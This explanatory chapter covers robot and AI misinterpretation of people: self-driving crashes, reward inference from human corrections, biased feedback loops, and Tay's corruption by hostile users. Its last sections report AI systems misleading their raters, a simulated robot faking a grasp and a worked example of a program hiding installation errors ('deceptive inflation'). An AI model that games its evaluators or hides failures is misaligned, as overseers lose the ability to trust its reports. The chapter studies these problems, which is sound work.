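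Other readings indicated that the woman was under the car. The car's body hid much of her from the lidar, but a camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Her body also resisted the car's movement, which made a front wheel spin. The software never registered that there was a person underneath, but it treated the spinning as a fault in the car's motion and stopped the car, which may have kept her from being dragged for up to 100 feet.

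According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. Koopman's timeline, taken from the same analysis, supports this only up to the first collision. He also notes that 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were already consistent with the two colliding. The software did not account for two other road users hitting each other, so it had no basis for slowing the car.

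Outsiders cannot check all of this because Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted, as the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2024) notes. It adds that the firm is known for working with defendants. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Their admissions are therefore more credible than their excuses. Exponent concedes, for example, that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

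On 2 November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

### What Cruise left out

People at the company committed a separate wrong in their account of the crash. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, according to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. In meetings that day with the federal road safety agency (NHTSA) and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. They had planned to play the full video and answer questions, but a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and the officials did not ask about the dragging. The video played without trouble only at a meeting with the city's transport, police and fire departments, where officials did ask about it.

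Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted it. In its own report, Quinn Emanuel attributes this largely to a paralegal working with little oversight, but Koopman points to messages in that report in which Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director approved a draft without it. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. One good reason is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting. But the firm worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. It also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the state officials failed to notice the dragging. The case for deception is stronger with the press. After its leaders knew what had happened, Cruise continued well into the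 afternoon to show journalists a video that ended before the dragging and to give them inaccurate background statements.

None of this makes the car's behaviour deliberate. It is not deceptive design either, because no feature of the car misled anyone. A full and prompt account from Cruise would not have fixed the engineering fault. Cruise would have had much less to hide if the car had stayed still after the collision.

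### Misreading people

Social robots have to interpret people's words, gestures and expressions, which are more ambiguous than the position of a body on a road. *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (Weiner and Korpan, 2026) tested how well Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google vision-language model built for robots, does this. The test material came from SHREC, a collection gathered from social robots that had spent a month with people in their everyday surroundings. The main test used conversations with a storytelling robot in people's homes. Three human annotators had marked where the robot made a social error or showed social skill, along with attributes such as the person's engagement.

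In the first task, the model had to classify stretches of conversation as containing an error, a sign of competence or neither. Working from transcripts, it was right 29.6% of the time, compared with a published score of 26% for GPT-4o-mini, an older general-purpose model. Neither model beat random guessing among the three labels, which would be right about 33% of the time. Weiner and Korpan observed that both models tended to label stretches as competence where the annotators had marked nothing. A robot with this tendency would often treat an unremarkable exchange as a success.

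On the second task, identifying social attributes, Gemini Robotics-ER scored 38.2% and GPT-4o-mini scored 41%. The difference is smaller than the four-point uncertainty in GPT-4o-mini's score. Adding a still picture raised Gemini Robotics-ER's score on the first task to 31.1% but lowered its score on the second to 34.2%, so more visual input does not reliably help a robot's software understand people.

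Weiner and Korpan suggest that the model may do better on judgments it can base on visible events, such as who spoke when, than on judgments about what a person feels or intends. They say this interpretation still needs testing. The two models also come from different companies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training for robots. The scoring for attributes counts only the model's top-ranked answer, so it may miss correct answers further down the list.

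SHREC keeps only labels on which annotators agree, but these labels can still be wrong, because several observers can agree that a woman looks bored when she is in pain. Psychologists have long disputed how much a face reveals about emotion. Paul Ekman argued that a few basic emotions, such as anger and fear, have characteristic expressions that people recognise across cultures. Lisa Feldman Barrett and other critics reply that people who feel the same emotion move their faces in different ways, and that the same movement can accompany different emotions or none. For example, someone may scowl because they are angry, concentrating or looking into the sun.

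If the critics are right, more photographs labelled "angry" will not solve the problem, because the software could become very good at predicting which faces observers call angry without learning who is angry. Ekman's view is more favourable to the technology, but a robot that looks only at the face could still be wrong, since people also hide their feelings or smile to be polite. On either view, a designer would do better to have the robot record "he frowned when I came in" than "he is angry with me", because the robot may be wrong about the anger and later evidence can explain the frown.

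### Three ways to misjudge a partner's next move

Misreading a person's movements can lead directly to physical contact. For *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded 164 hours of two robot arms working opposite a person while human operators controlled the arms. They argue that most robots learn from recordings with nobody else in the scene, so their training never includes a hand reaching across the table. They trained two existing robot models on the new recordings and tested them on six tasks, with 20 trials per task.

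The typical mistake depended on the person's role. When the person and the robot did a job together, such as clearing and dusting a shelf, the robot tended to start its next step before the person had finished theirs. When they worked side by side on separate jobs, it collided with them. When the person gave directions by pointing, it picked the wrong object. Recordings with people in them reduced the collisions and the pointing errors compared with recordings of the robot alone. (Working together on one job had no robot-only version to compare.)

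The better model, π₀.₅, succeeded in 75.8% of trials on average, ranging from 45% for cleaning the shelf to 95% for serving donuts and setting out dishes. It drew back all 92 times the person's arm entered its working area. The other model, GR00T N1.6, drew back 89% of the time when sorting waste and 95% when packing boxes. These are good results for a laboratory, but a robot that fails to draw back one time in ten or twenty would often collide with someone who works beside it all day.

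The average success rate of π₀.₅ fell to 65.0% when the person wore colours missing from the training recordings, and to 64.2% with people whose body shapes were unfamiliar. Each average comes from 120 trials, so chance could account for part of the drop. Most of the additional failures were clumsy handling, but the robot also misread pointing more often when people had unfamiliar body shapes. These misreadings begin to resemble unintended bias. All the recordings came from ten people, and a robot trained on them may follow some people's gestures less reliably than others'.

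### Acting under uncertainty

A robot does not have to act on the most probable explanation. It can also weigh how bad each mistake would be. If p is the probability that the man on the sofa has collapsed, the robot should check on him whenever

p × (cost of missing a collapse) > (1 − p) × (cost of waking him from a nap)

Suppose a robot sees a man lying still and estimates a 2% chance that he has collapsed and a 98% chance that he is asleep. If missing a collapse is 1,000 times as bad as waking him, the expected harm is 20 if the robot doesn't check and 0.98 if it does. The robot should therefore check even though he is probably asleep, and it should do so whenever the chance of a collapse is above about 0.1%.

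This works only if the probabilities are reliable. A model is calibrated if, for example, the labels it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. A model that is calibrated on familiar data may not be calibrated on unfamiliar data. A classifier with a fixed list of labels has to divide its probability among them, so it can confidently label an object that fits none of them. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of one, chosen so that the set contains the right label in, say, 95% of cases. The planner can then prepare for everything in the set. But that guarantee also requires new situations to resemble those used to set up the method.

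In Tempe, the system changed its label for one object repeatedly within four seconds, a fairly plain sign that none of the labels could be trusted. A planner that took this into account could have slowed the car early and gently. But labels may flicker often in ordinary traffic, and a car that slowed down for every flicker would be tiresome and might cause rear-end collisions. Uber's one-second pause addressed the same worry about false alarms. It prevented needless braking but increased the risk to anyone who was really in the car's path.

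Once a robot is uncertain enough, it needs a fallback action that is safe whatever the truth is. For self-driving cars, this is called a minimal risk condition, a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash, though Koopman notes that nothing guarantees the risk is actually minimal. In Tempe, the safe default was to brake, but the software held it back. In San Francisco, the car had already stopped, then dragged the woman along the road as it manoeuvred to reach a minimal risk condition.

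The Cruise car's software wrongly registered a side impact, so it chose to pull over as the cautious fallback. A fallback protects people from a misreading only if it doesn't depend on that reading. Koopman proposes that after a collision a car should wait briefly for a remote operator and not move until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including under the car. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

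Waiting can also cause harm, which helps to explain the design. Stranded Cruise cars had blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews, and Koopman thinks the resulting criticism may have encouraged the company to get cars out of the way quickly. With robot arms, stopping can even cause a collision. In an early version of one HABIT task, the operators made the arms pause when a person reached in. The robot that learned from the operators often collided with people, and it avoided them only after the operators started pulling the arms back.

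A robot can also ask for help. Weiner and Korpan suggest that a robot that is unsure of a person's state could take a cautious action or hand over to another robot with a better view. Another robot that runs the same model may well make the same mistake, so a person is a safer choice. The care robot could speak to the man on the sofa and ring his daughter if he doesn't answer. It would need a time limit for his reply, because a robot that has learned to wait for a signal may keep waiting when none comes. Song and colleagues saw this when they removed the person from a task in which π₀.₅ had learned to act on a pointing hand, and the robot stayed where it was.

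## Misreading what a person wants

A robot that learns from people can misread what they want even if it avoids the mistakes of the cars in Tempe and San Francisco, which misjudged where people were or where they were heading. The care robot that took an irritable wave as a wish to be left alone may have measured the man's hand movement accurately. Its mistake was in reward inference, which means working out what a person wants from what they do.

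### How a push becomes a preference

Most people couldn't write down a reward for carrying a cup of coffee across a table, but they can show a robot how to do it. They can give a demonstration by guiding the arm through the whole movement, and the software then searches for a reward under which that movement would have been a good choice. They can also let the arm follow its own plan and correct it with a push, and the software then compares the new movement with the planned one. Corrections take less effort, but a one-second push gives the software much less information than a full demonstration.

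The software usually describes a movement by a few features, such as the cup's height above the table, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them:

R(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + …

Here x is a movement, φ₁(x) and φ₂(x) are its feature values, and each weight θ measures how much the person cares about the corresponding feature. In many systems the designer picks the features and the robot learns only the weights. If no feature measures the distance to a laptop, no set of weights can express "stay away from the laptop".

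To get from behaviour to weights, the robot also needs a human model. The usual one makes a choice more probable the more reward it brings:

P(x) = exp(β·R(x)) / Z

P(x) is the probability that the person chooses x, which can be a whole demonstration or a single push. R is the reward function the robot supposes the person has. Z is the sum of exp(β·R(x′)) over every x′ the person could have chosen, and dividing by it makes the probabilities total 1. β measures how reliably the person acts on R. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large the person almost always chooses the option with the highest R. Roboticists call this the Boltzmann model.

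The robot starts with a probability for each candidate reward and updates it with Bayes' rule. A candidate gains probability if it made the person's choice likely.

### When the true reason is missing

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a table and passes close to an open laptop. The laptop's owner pushes the arm away, and because of where she is standing, the push also lowers the cup. The designer has supplied two candidate rewards, "keep the cup low" and "keep the cup close", meaning close to the person. Neither has anything to do with laptops. The push scores 1.0 under the first and 0.2 under the second (invented figures). If both candidates start out equally probable and have equal normalising sums, only the difference between the scores matters:

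odds of "low" against "close" = exp(β × (1.0 − 0.2))

At β = 5 the odds are exp(4), or about 55 to 1, so the robot gives "keep the cup low" a probability of 98%. At β = 0.5 the odds are exp(0.4), or about 1.5 to 1, and the probability is 60%.

The robot is wrong either way, but at β = 5 it is also confident. It will carry the next cup low, quite possibly just above the keyboard. The 98% shows only that "low" explains the push far better than "close" does. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed candidates, which don't include the owner's real reason.

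Designers often fix β before the robot interacts with its user, and that value determines whether the robot treats a single push as weak or nearly conclusive evidence of what the user wants.

### Noticing that nothing fits

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) proposed that the robot should estimate both β and the weights from the person's behaviour. Suppose a person can choose among three pushes that score 1, 0.5 and 0 under some candidate reward. The model gives the middle push a probability of about 8% at β = 5 and 33% at β = 0, so β = 0 better explains a person choosing that push. When behaviour looks mediocre under every candidate reward, the robot estimates a low β for all of them and so barely changes the probabilities it assigns to them.

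Corrections call for a quick calculation, because the arm has to react while the person is still holding it. Bobu and colleagues derived this estimate:

β̂ = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here u is the person's push, and u* is the weakest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. The number k counts the independent directions in which a person can push, and λ sets how strongly people dislike effort in the model. Suppose the only feature is the cup's height. A push of 3 units down and 1 unit sideways has a squared strength of 10, while a push of 3 units straight down has a squared strength of 9, so the difference is 1. With 3 units down and 9 sideways, the difference is 90 − 9 = 81, and the estimate of β is 81 times lower. The sideways effort didn't change the cup's height, so the person was probably trying to change something else. The robot therefore learns less from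 the push, scaling its update by the probability that one of its features can explain it.

Bobu and colleagues first tried the idea on demonstrations. Twelve people guided a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. In this experiment the robot had features for the laptop, the efficiency of the movement and the height above the table. When the researchers asked people to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights, with a high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. The robot had no feature for the distance between the cup and a person's body, so when people were asked to keep the cup away from themselves, the probabilities spread almost evenly over all the candidates, at the lowest values of β, reflecting the robot's uncertainty about what they wanted.

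This result did not hold from a different starting position, where some of the people who were protecting their bodies also happened to keep the cup away from the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Estimating β can't catch this kind of error, because a wrong reason that predicts the same movement fits the data as well as the right one. The same goes for the owner's push. If 1.0 is the best score any push can get under "keep the cup low", the estimate of β will be high and the robot will stay confident. It will detect a problem only if a push straight down would have scored much better.

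The final study tested corrections while the robot was learning. Twelve people corrected the arm in four tasks, two of which involved a feature the robot lacked. Each person worked with one version that estimated β and one that kept it fixed. When the feature was missing, the version that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the movement the researchers had specified (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two versions did not differ significantly. Participants also rated the version that estimated β better at leaving alone the parts of the task that were already right.

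They did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because the method only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing, and a robot with no feature for the laptop still doesn't learn to avoid it.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot that can't explain a push could ask for clarification or, when assisting someone at close quarters, ignore the correction and continue its task. Continuing seems a poor choice around a frail person. The man in the flat might shove the robot's arm away because it is pressing on his bruised shoulder. If the robot has no feature for his shoulder, it will interpret the shove as noise, but it should at least stop pressing.

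Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the human, so it may treat some people's corrections as less meaningful than others'. They calibrated it on pushes from a dozen volunteers, and everyone in the final study was between 18 and 30. A robot calibrated on people with steady hands might dismiss many corrections from an older man with a tremor, which would be an unintended bias in whose wishes the robot learns.

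### Asking about the unclear feature

A person can also leave a robot unsure about a feature it does have. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may move it past the laptop at a different distance each time, perhaps because she doesn't care about the laptop, or because she cares but has too much else to attend to.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, show why demonstrations alone can't settle this. They give each feature its own β, which measures how consistently the person attended to it:

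P(x) is proportional to exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(x) + β₂θ₂φ₂(x) + …)

Each β appears only multiplied by its θ, so a person who doesn't care about the laptop (θ = 0) behaves identically to one who cares but isn't attending to it (β = 0). More demonstrations of the same kind would not distinguish them.

Their robot looks for features whose values vary a lot between demonstrations, which suggests that the person wasn't controlling them. It then names the feature in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks the person for more demonstrations. When the robot learns from these, it assumes a high β for the feature it named and a low β for the others.

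Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The researchers told them that the mug should stay upright, close to the tabletop, and away from electronics and people. Participants then gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under each of three conditions. The table shows how much these extra demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward, on a scale where the best and worst available movements differ by 1.

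| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Average change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Performed the movement it had learned so far | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

The advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant but small, and most of it came from how the robot used the answers. When Merker and colleagues had the robot weight all features equally, the change in the third condition was −0.017, about the same as in the others. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The sentence did affect what people did, though. Those given it mostly reported concentrating on the named feature, whereas those who had watched the robot's movement often picked the wrong thing to correct.

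Participants did not find the task significantly less demanding when the robot named the feature. Five liked that condition best, five preferred to watch the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. The researchers chose the feature the robot named, so it was always the right one, and the results don't show what happens when the robot asks about the wrong one. The method also works only if the important features are already on the robot's list, so a robot with only "low" and "close" on its list would never ask about the laptop.

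### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

When a person drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves further from the table's edge, takes a longer path and bends its joints differently, and any of these could be the reason for the drag. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a system that replays the same robot movement while the person rearranges a virtual scene until the movement is acceptable. If the person slides the laptop out of the way, the arm's path and posture stay the same, so they can't be the reason for the change.

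Scene edits can also express wishes that pushing the robot's arm can't. Someone who wants a cup on the table to be further from the laptop can't show this by moving the arm, because that doesn't change the distance between the two objects.

Ngui and colleagues tested four learning models on a scene in which a harmless cup stood beside the laptop. None of them learned from the robot's movements that the laptop was the problem. They heavily penalized the area where the laptop and cup had first stood, so a robot using this result would presumably keep avoiding that area after someone moved the laptop. With scene edits, one model learned something close to the correct rule. Two others avoided far too wide an area, and the fourth, an older method with little information about the scene, never linked the penalty to the laptop.

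The successful model relied on measurements that its designers built in by hand, such as the arm's position relative to each object. The researchers also made all the edits themselves and ran no user study. Ordinary people may edit less cleanly. Someone who moves the laptop might also push the cup aside, and the robot would again have two possible reasons to choose from.

### How people really teach

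The exponential model assumes that a person pursues one fixed reward and deviates from it only through random mistakes. People who teach a robot don't behave this way, and their deviations follow patterns.

One pattern is that people use praise to communicate. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, cite earlier experiments in which teachers used rewards and punishments to tell the learner what they wanted, and not as amounts for it to collect. Suppose the man says "good" whenever the care robot turns towards his table. He means "yes, keep going". A robot that counts each "good" as a point can earn more by turning away and back again than by delivering the tablet. (Robots that learn from people's approval ratings face a related problem.)

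Hilpert and colleagues then studied what people would do if no interface restricted them. They showed 34 people six videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One robot was learning to clean a floor without breaking vases, and the other to push a box of medication across a table. After each video, participants described how they would help, which gave 204 answers.

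Many answers don't fit a model in which the person rates or corrects movements against a fixed standard. Some people judged the robot by how well it did the task, while others compared it with its own past performance and wanted to acknowledge progress even though it was still doing badly. Some wanted to give it a map or a better sensor, and others wanted to remove some of the vases. The mix of approaches also changed between stages of training. Some said they would deliberately hold back so that the robot could learn by itself, and a robot that treats the absence of a correction as approval would misread them.

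The participants only watched recordings, and they might act differently with a moving arm in front of them. Hilpert and colleagues chose this set-up on purpose, because people who teach a live robot adapt to its quirks. Their results therefore describe how people would like to teach a robot more than how they would teach one at home.

People also often correct robots late. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm whose task was to put shaped blocks into matching holes. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them, but it followed fixed plans, some of which aimed at the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one. Many participants waited until the movement was nearly over to correct it.

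A robot that takes such timing literally will treat everything before the push as acceptable, even though the person may have been giving the robot a chance or may not have seen where it was going. Wang and colleagues report that in their earlier work, people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. So a push can depend on what the person thinks of the robot as well as on what the person wants.

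Wang and colleagues trained one model to predict people's corrections from seven features of the robot's motion, including whether it was heading straight for the goal and how easy its goal was to infer. A second model received only the measure of path efficiency that serves as the reward in the usual exponential model. The first model was better at predicting whether people would step in. It was also better at predicting when they would do so, once it had to cover corrections made more than 70% of the way through the movement. This is good evidence against the common shortcut of equating reward with path efficiency, but weaker evidence against the exponential formula itself, because a designer could include more than efficiency in the reward, R.

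The timing of a correction can mislead a robot, but it can also help the robot infer what a person wants. When Wang and colleagues combined timing with where the person grabbed the arm and the direction of the first movement, they could infer the intended hole better than from timing or position information alone. This held for corrections in the first 90% of the movement, but when they included later ones, adding timing made the inference worse than using position alone. Timing also didn't improve the inference once the person had let go, since people usually released the arm very near the hole.

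Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, drop the assumption that a correction shows the best possible movement. They assume only that the corrected movement is better than the one it replaced, and that the robot's behaviour was getting worse just before the person stepped in. Their analysis uses corrections from the first 90% of the movement, which left 876 cases from the same data and suggests how many people had waited until the end. Comparisons of behaviour before the correction were best for predicting when people would step in, while moment-by-moment comparisons of the corrected and planned movements were good for inferring the goal. A model that used both did well at both tasks, including with people whose corrections it had not trained on. No robot has yet acted on these learned values, so it is not known whether they would reduce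 the number of corrections people have to make.

### How this differs from biased data and a badly written reward

A biased dataset can produce a similar failure but needs a different repair. If a person detector misses wheelchair users because its training pictures showed too few of them, adding more such pictures may help. In the laptop example, the robot recorded the push accurately and would have drawn the same conclusion if anyone else had pushed the same way. The repair there is to add the missing feature or change the robot's model of the human.

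A badly written reward is wrong before anyone touches the robot. When the designers penalised annoyed gestures but forgot about missed doses, the robot pursued exactly the reward they had written. An engineer could find the fault by reading the reward, without any record of the man's behaviour. With reward inference, the designers may never have written "keep the cup low" as a goal. The robot selected that goal in response to a push, and would have selected a different one if the push had been in another direction.

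Misinterpretation is harder to distinguish from unintended bias when designers choose the features, because leaving out the laptop is an oversight much like leaving out the missed doses. An engineer can test for this omission by adding a laptop feature and rerunning the inference on the recorded push. If "avoid the laptop" then ranks highest, the error probably came from the original feature list.

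### Whether more data cures the error

More data does help when the robot's list of possible reasons includes the right one and people are merely imprecise. Bobu and colleagues asked their 12 demonstrators to keep the cup close to the table, which was one of the robot's features. The best movement under the robot's formula was to lower the cup to the table at once and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration was consistent with several possible reasons. All 12 together pointed clearly to the right one.

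When the robot doesn't consider the person's real reason, repeated corrections make it more certain of a wrong one. Each push of the same kind multiplies the odds by the same factor. At β = 0.5, the owner's first push leaves the robot only 60% sure that she wants the cup low, but it is 88% sure after five pushes and 98% sure after ten, the same as after a single push at β = 5. A low β delays the false certainty but doesn't prevent it. This must be maddening for the owner, because every attempt to protect the laptop strengthens the robot's conclusion that she is correcting the cup's height.

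Estimating β doesn't reliably prevent this either. If every push happens to fit "low" well, the robot has no evidence of a misfit, and more pushes of the same kind won't provide any.

Pushes made with the laptop in different positions can reveal the problem. Suppose the owner moves the laptop to a place where pushing the arm away from it raises the cup and brings it closer to her. This reverses the scores, to 0.2 for "low" and 1.0 for "close", and one push in each position brings the odds back to even. If the robot estimates β, the estimate should fall, because neither candidate fits both pushes well. But a single push in the second position has almost no effect if the robot has already seen many in the first. With nine pushes in the first position, one in the second and β fixed at 5, the odds in favour of "low" are exp(32), or about 79 trillion to 1.

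The experiments show the same limits. When Bobu and colleagues pooled demonstrations from people who had accidentally avoided the laptop and people who had not, the robot was less confident than in the clear cases, but it still leaned towards the laptop. In Merker and colleagues' study, three extra demonstrations per task made the learned reward slightly worse on average unless the robot had named a feature and weighted the answers accordingly.

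Even perfectly varied data can only show that the robot's list of features is inadequate. Someone still has to program the missing feature or teach it to the robot, as Ngui and colleagues try to do with scene edits. A designer could start with a much longer list, or with a neural network that can represent almost any preference. The robot would then be more likely to be able to represent the person's true reason, but also a wrong one that fits the first few pushes. Bobu and colleagues expect that such a robot would need many more, and more varied, examples before a misfit became apparent. Few people will push an arm away from a laptop in ten different positions to help the robot learn. The robot could ask an open question such as "What should I do differently?", which doesn't depend on its list, but the software would still have to turn an answer like "mind the laptop" into something it can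 measure.

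## Feedback loops and deception that nobody designed

The laptop's owner kept pushing the robot arm, so the robot kept receiving evidence, though it misread that evidence. A robot that chooses whom to approach can deprive itself of evidence, as the care robot did by visiting the man less often.

### Three refusals in a museum

Suppose a museum robot offers tours to visitors, and its software sorts them into younger and older adults. On average, each group accepts half of the offers it receives. The robot makes three offers to each group, then always approaches the group that has accepted more often so far.

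The chance that the first three older visitors all refuse is (1/2)³, or 1 in 8. If they do, the robot estimates their acceptance rate as zero. If at least one younger visitor has accepted, the estimated rate for younger visitors will always stay above zero, so the robot never approaches an older visitor again. The same can happen with the groups reversed. The chance that the robot ends up avoiding one of the two groups this way is 2 × 1/8 × 7/8, or about 22%.

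An error in the opposite direction would correct itself. If the first three older visitors had all accepted, the robot would have approached many more of them, and their refusals would have brought its estimate back down towards 50%. The pessimistic error lasts because it stops the robot from collecting the data that would correct it.

The mistake starts as learned misinterpretation, when three older visitors turn down a tour because they are in a hurry and the robot concludes that older visitors don't like tours. It then also becomes an unintended bias, because the robot keeps treating older visitors worse than younger ones. The groups never differed, and no skewed training set was involved, although the designers contributed by having the software sort visitors by age. After a year, the robot's records might show that older visitors accepted none of 3 offers and younger visitors accepted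 10,000 of 20,000. A manager who compared only the percentages would think the robot was right about older visitors.

Deliberate exploration breaks the loop. Suppose the robot picks a group at random for 10% of its offers, so that 5% of all offers go to older visitors even when it rates them last. At 200 offers a day, older visitors get ten and accept about five. The robot's estimate for them rises from 0 to 5/13, or 38%, after one day and to about 49% after two weeks. It will still make most of its offers to whichever group has the slightly higher estimate, so a museum that wants equal treatment has to require it directly.

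Another method adds a bonus for groups the robot knows little about:

score = acceptance rate + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of offers so far and n is the number made to that group. If older visitors have refused all three of their offers and younger visitors have accepted about half of their nine, the scores are 1.29 and 1.24, so the robot tries an older visitor again. Just softening the estimate doesn't help. If the robot started each group with one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary refusal, three refusals would leave the estimated acceptance rate for older visitors at 20%, still too low for the robot to try them again.

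*Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, by Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, traces some human stereotypes to the same process. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found it in language models in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. They adapted a method from psychology and had models assign tasks to members of invented groups that did not really differ. The models came to give different groups different tasks, and did so less fairly than human participants. They report that newer and larger models were less fair. Telling the models to be fair changed little, but promising a bonus for diverse choices made them much less biased.

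These experiments involved no robots, but they matter for robots that use a language model to choose actions. Even if a developer removed every stereotype from the pretrained model, the robot could develop a new one in its first week of use.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to sound like a good-natured young American woman. Microsoft said Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its speech to each person (Fortune, 2016). Microsoft already had a chatbot in China, Xiaoice, that was talking with 15 million people.

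Within hours of its launch, Tay was posting racist messages. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it first parroted such remarks and eventually produced its own. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Two days after the launch, Microsoft research executive Peter Lee apologised for the tweets in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He called them unintended and said they did not represent how the company had designed Tay.

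To make the chatbot friendly, its designers let strangers' messages shape what it wrote. Hostile users organised a campaign to make it offensive, and the learning process handled their messages like any other conversation. Although these users never touched the chatbot's code, their actions fit the definition of malicious programming because they gave the system training and commands in order to cause harm.

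People often describe Tay as a case of bias. Mitchell (2018), in *Biased Data the Real Danger of AI*, calls it a famous illustration of how human bias influences computers and writes that Tay worked out that hate brings popularity. Microsoft's statements describe abuse by users and don't mention popularity as a goal. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson commented under the article that deliberate misuse is a greater threat than biased data, and Tay supports her point better than Mitchell's.

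Microsoft's explanation puts most of the blame on outsiders, which is in the company's interest. But Microsoft had released a program that learned from anyone on Twitter, and it should have expected some of them to be hostile.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found that a committed minority of adversarial language models could impose a new convention on a larger population of models that learned from one another. Strong collective biases also emerged among models that showed no bias individually. If robots in a fleet learned from each other in this way, testing one robot alone could miss these effects.

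### A hand in front of the camera

Tay's hostile users meant to corrupt it, but careful raters with good intentions can also train a robot to mislead them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed a way of training simulated robots on human judgments. It repeats three steps:

1. The robot tries out movements, and a person sees two video clips of them, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one.
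2. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, using the same exponential choice model as robots that learn from corrections.
3. The policy trains to get high scores from the reward model, and its new movements supply the next clips.

With 700 human comparisons, the robots learned most of the test tasks nearly as well as with the true reward. The raters had instructions to judge only what they saw in a clip, which limits the learned reward to what the camera shows.

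OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It placed its hand between the camera and an object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object.

The raters saw flat video, where a hand hovering in front of an object can look like a hand grasping it. They preferred clips in which the robot seemed to hold the object, so the reward model learned to score that appearance highly, and the policy was trained only on those scores. Suppose, for illustration, that a real grasp succeeds once in ten attempts and the illusion succeeds nine times in ten. The illusion would then be approved nine times as often. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

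More raters would not have solved this problem. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that 10% of answers were random. Random errors average out over many comparisons, but the raters all watched the hand from the same angle, so they made the same mistake.

More rounds of rating would not have helped either. Christiano and colleagues did find it important to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they used only early ones, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. People can correct this kind of behaviour once they see it in new clips. The raters who watched the hand also saw new clips, but they would have kept approving of its behaviour.

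### What the rater can't see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this problem into mathematics. Let G be the true value of what the system did, and let G_obs be the value that a rater would expect after seeing only part of it. Training on ratings increases the average of G_obs, whatever happens to G. The rater's overestimate and underestimate are:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

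E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

In one of their examples, an assistant program has to install software while the rater reads a log. The program can install it normally, install it with error messages switched off, or skip it. A successful installation shows up in the log whether or not error messages are switched off, but if the log is empty, the rater can't tell whether the program skipped the installation or hid a failure.

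Suppose the installation works half the time (the figures are invented). A success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6, and skipping the step 0. The rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure, and so values an empty log at −0.6.

| Behaviour | Average true value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install with errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
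| Install with errors hidden | 0 | 2.7 |
| Skip the step | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on these ratings would produce a program that hides its errors. Honest installation would score better only if the rater were more than 83% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure, and few people are that suspicious.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which a policy increases both the rater's average overestimate and its own rating. They contrast it with overjustification, in which a policy gives up some true value to stop the rater from underestimating it, as when a robot pauses to hold every cup up to the camera.

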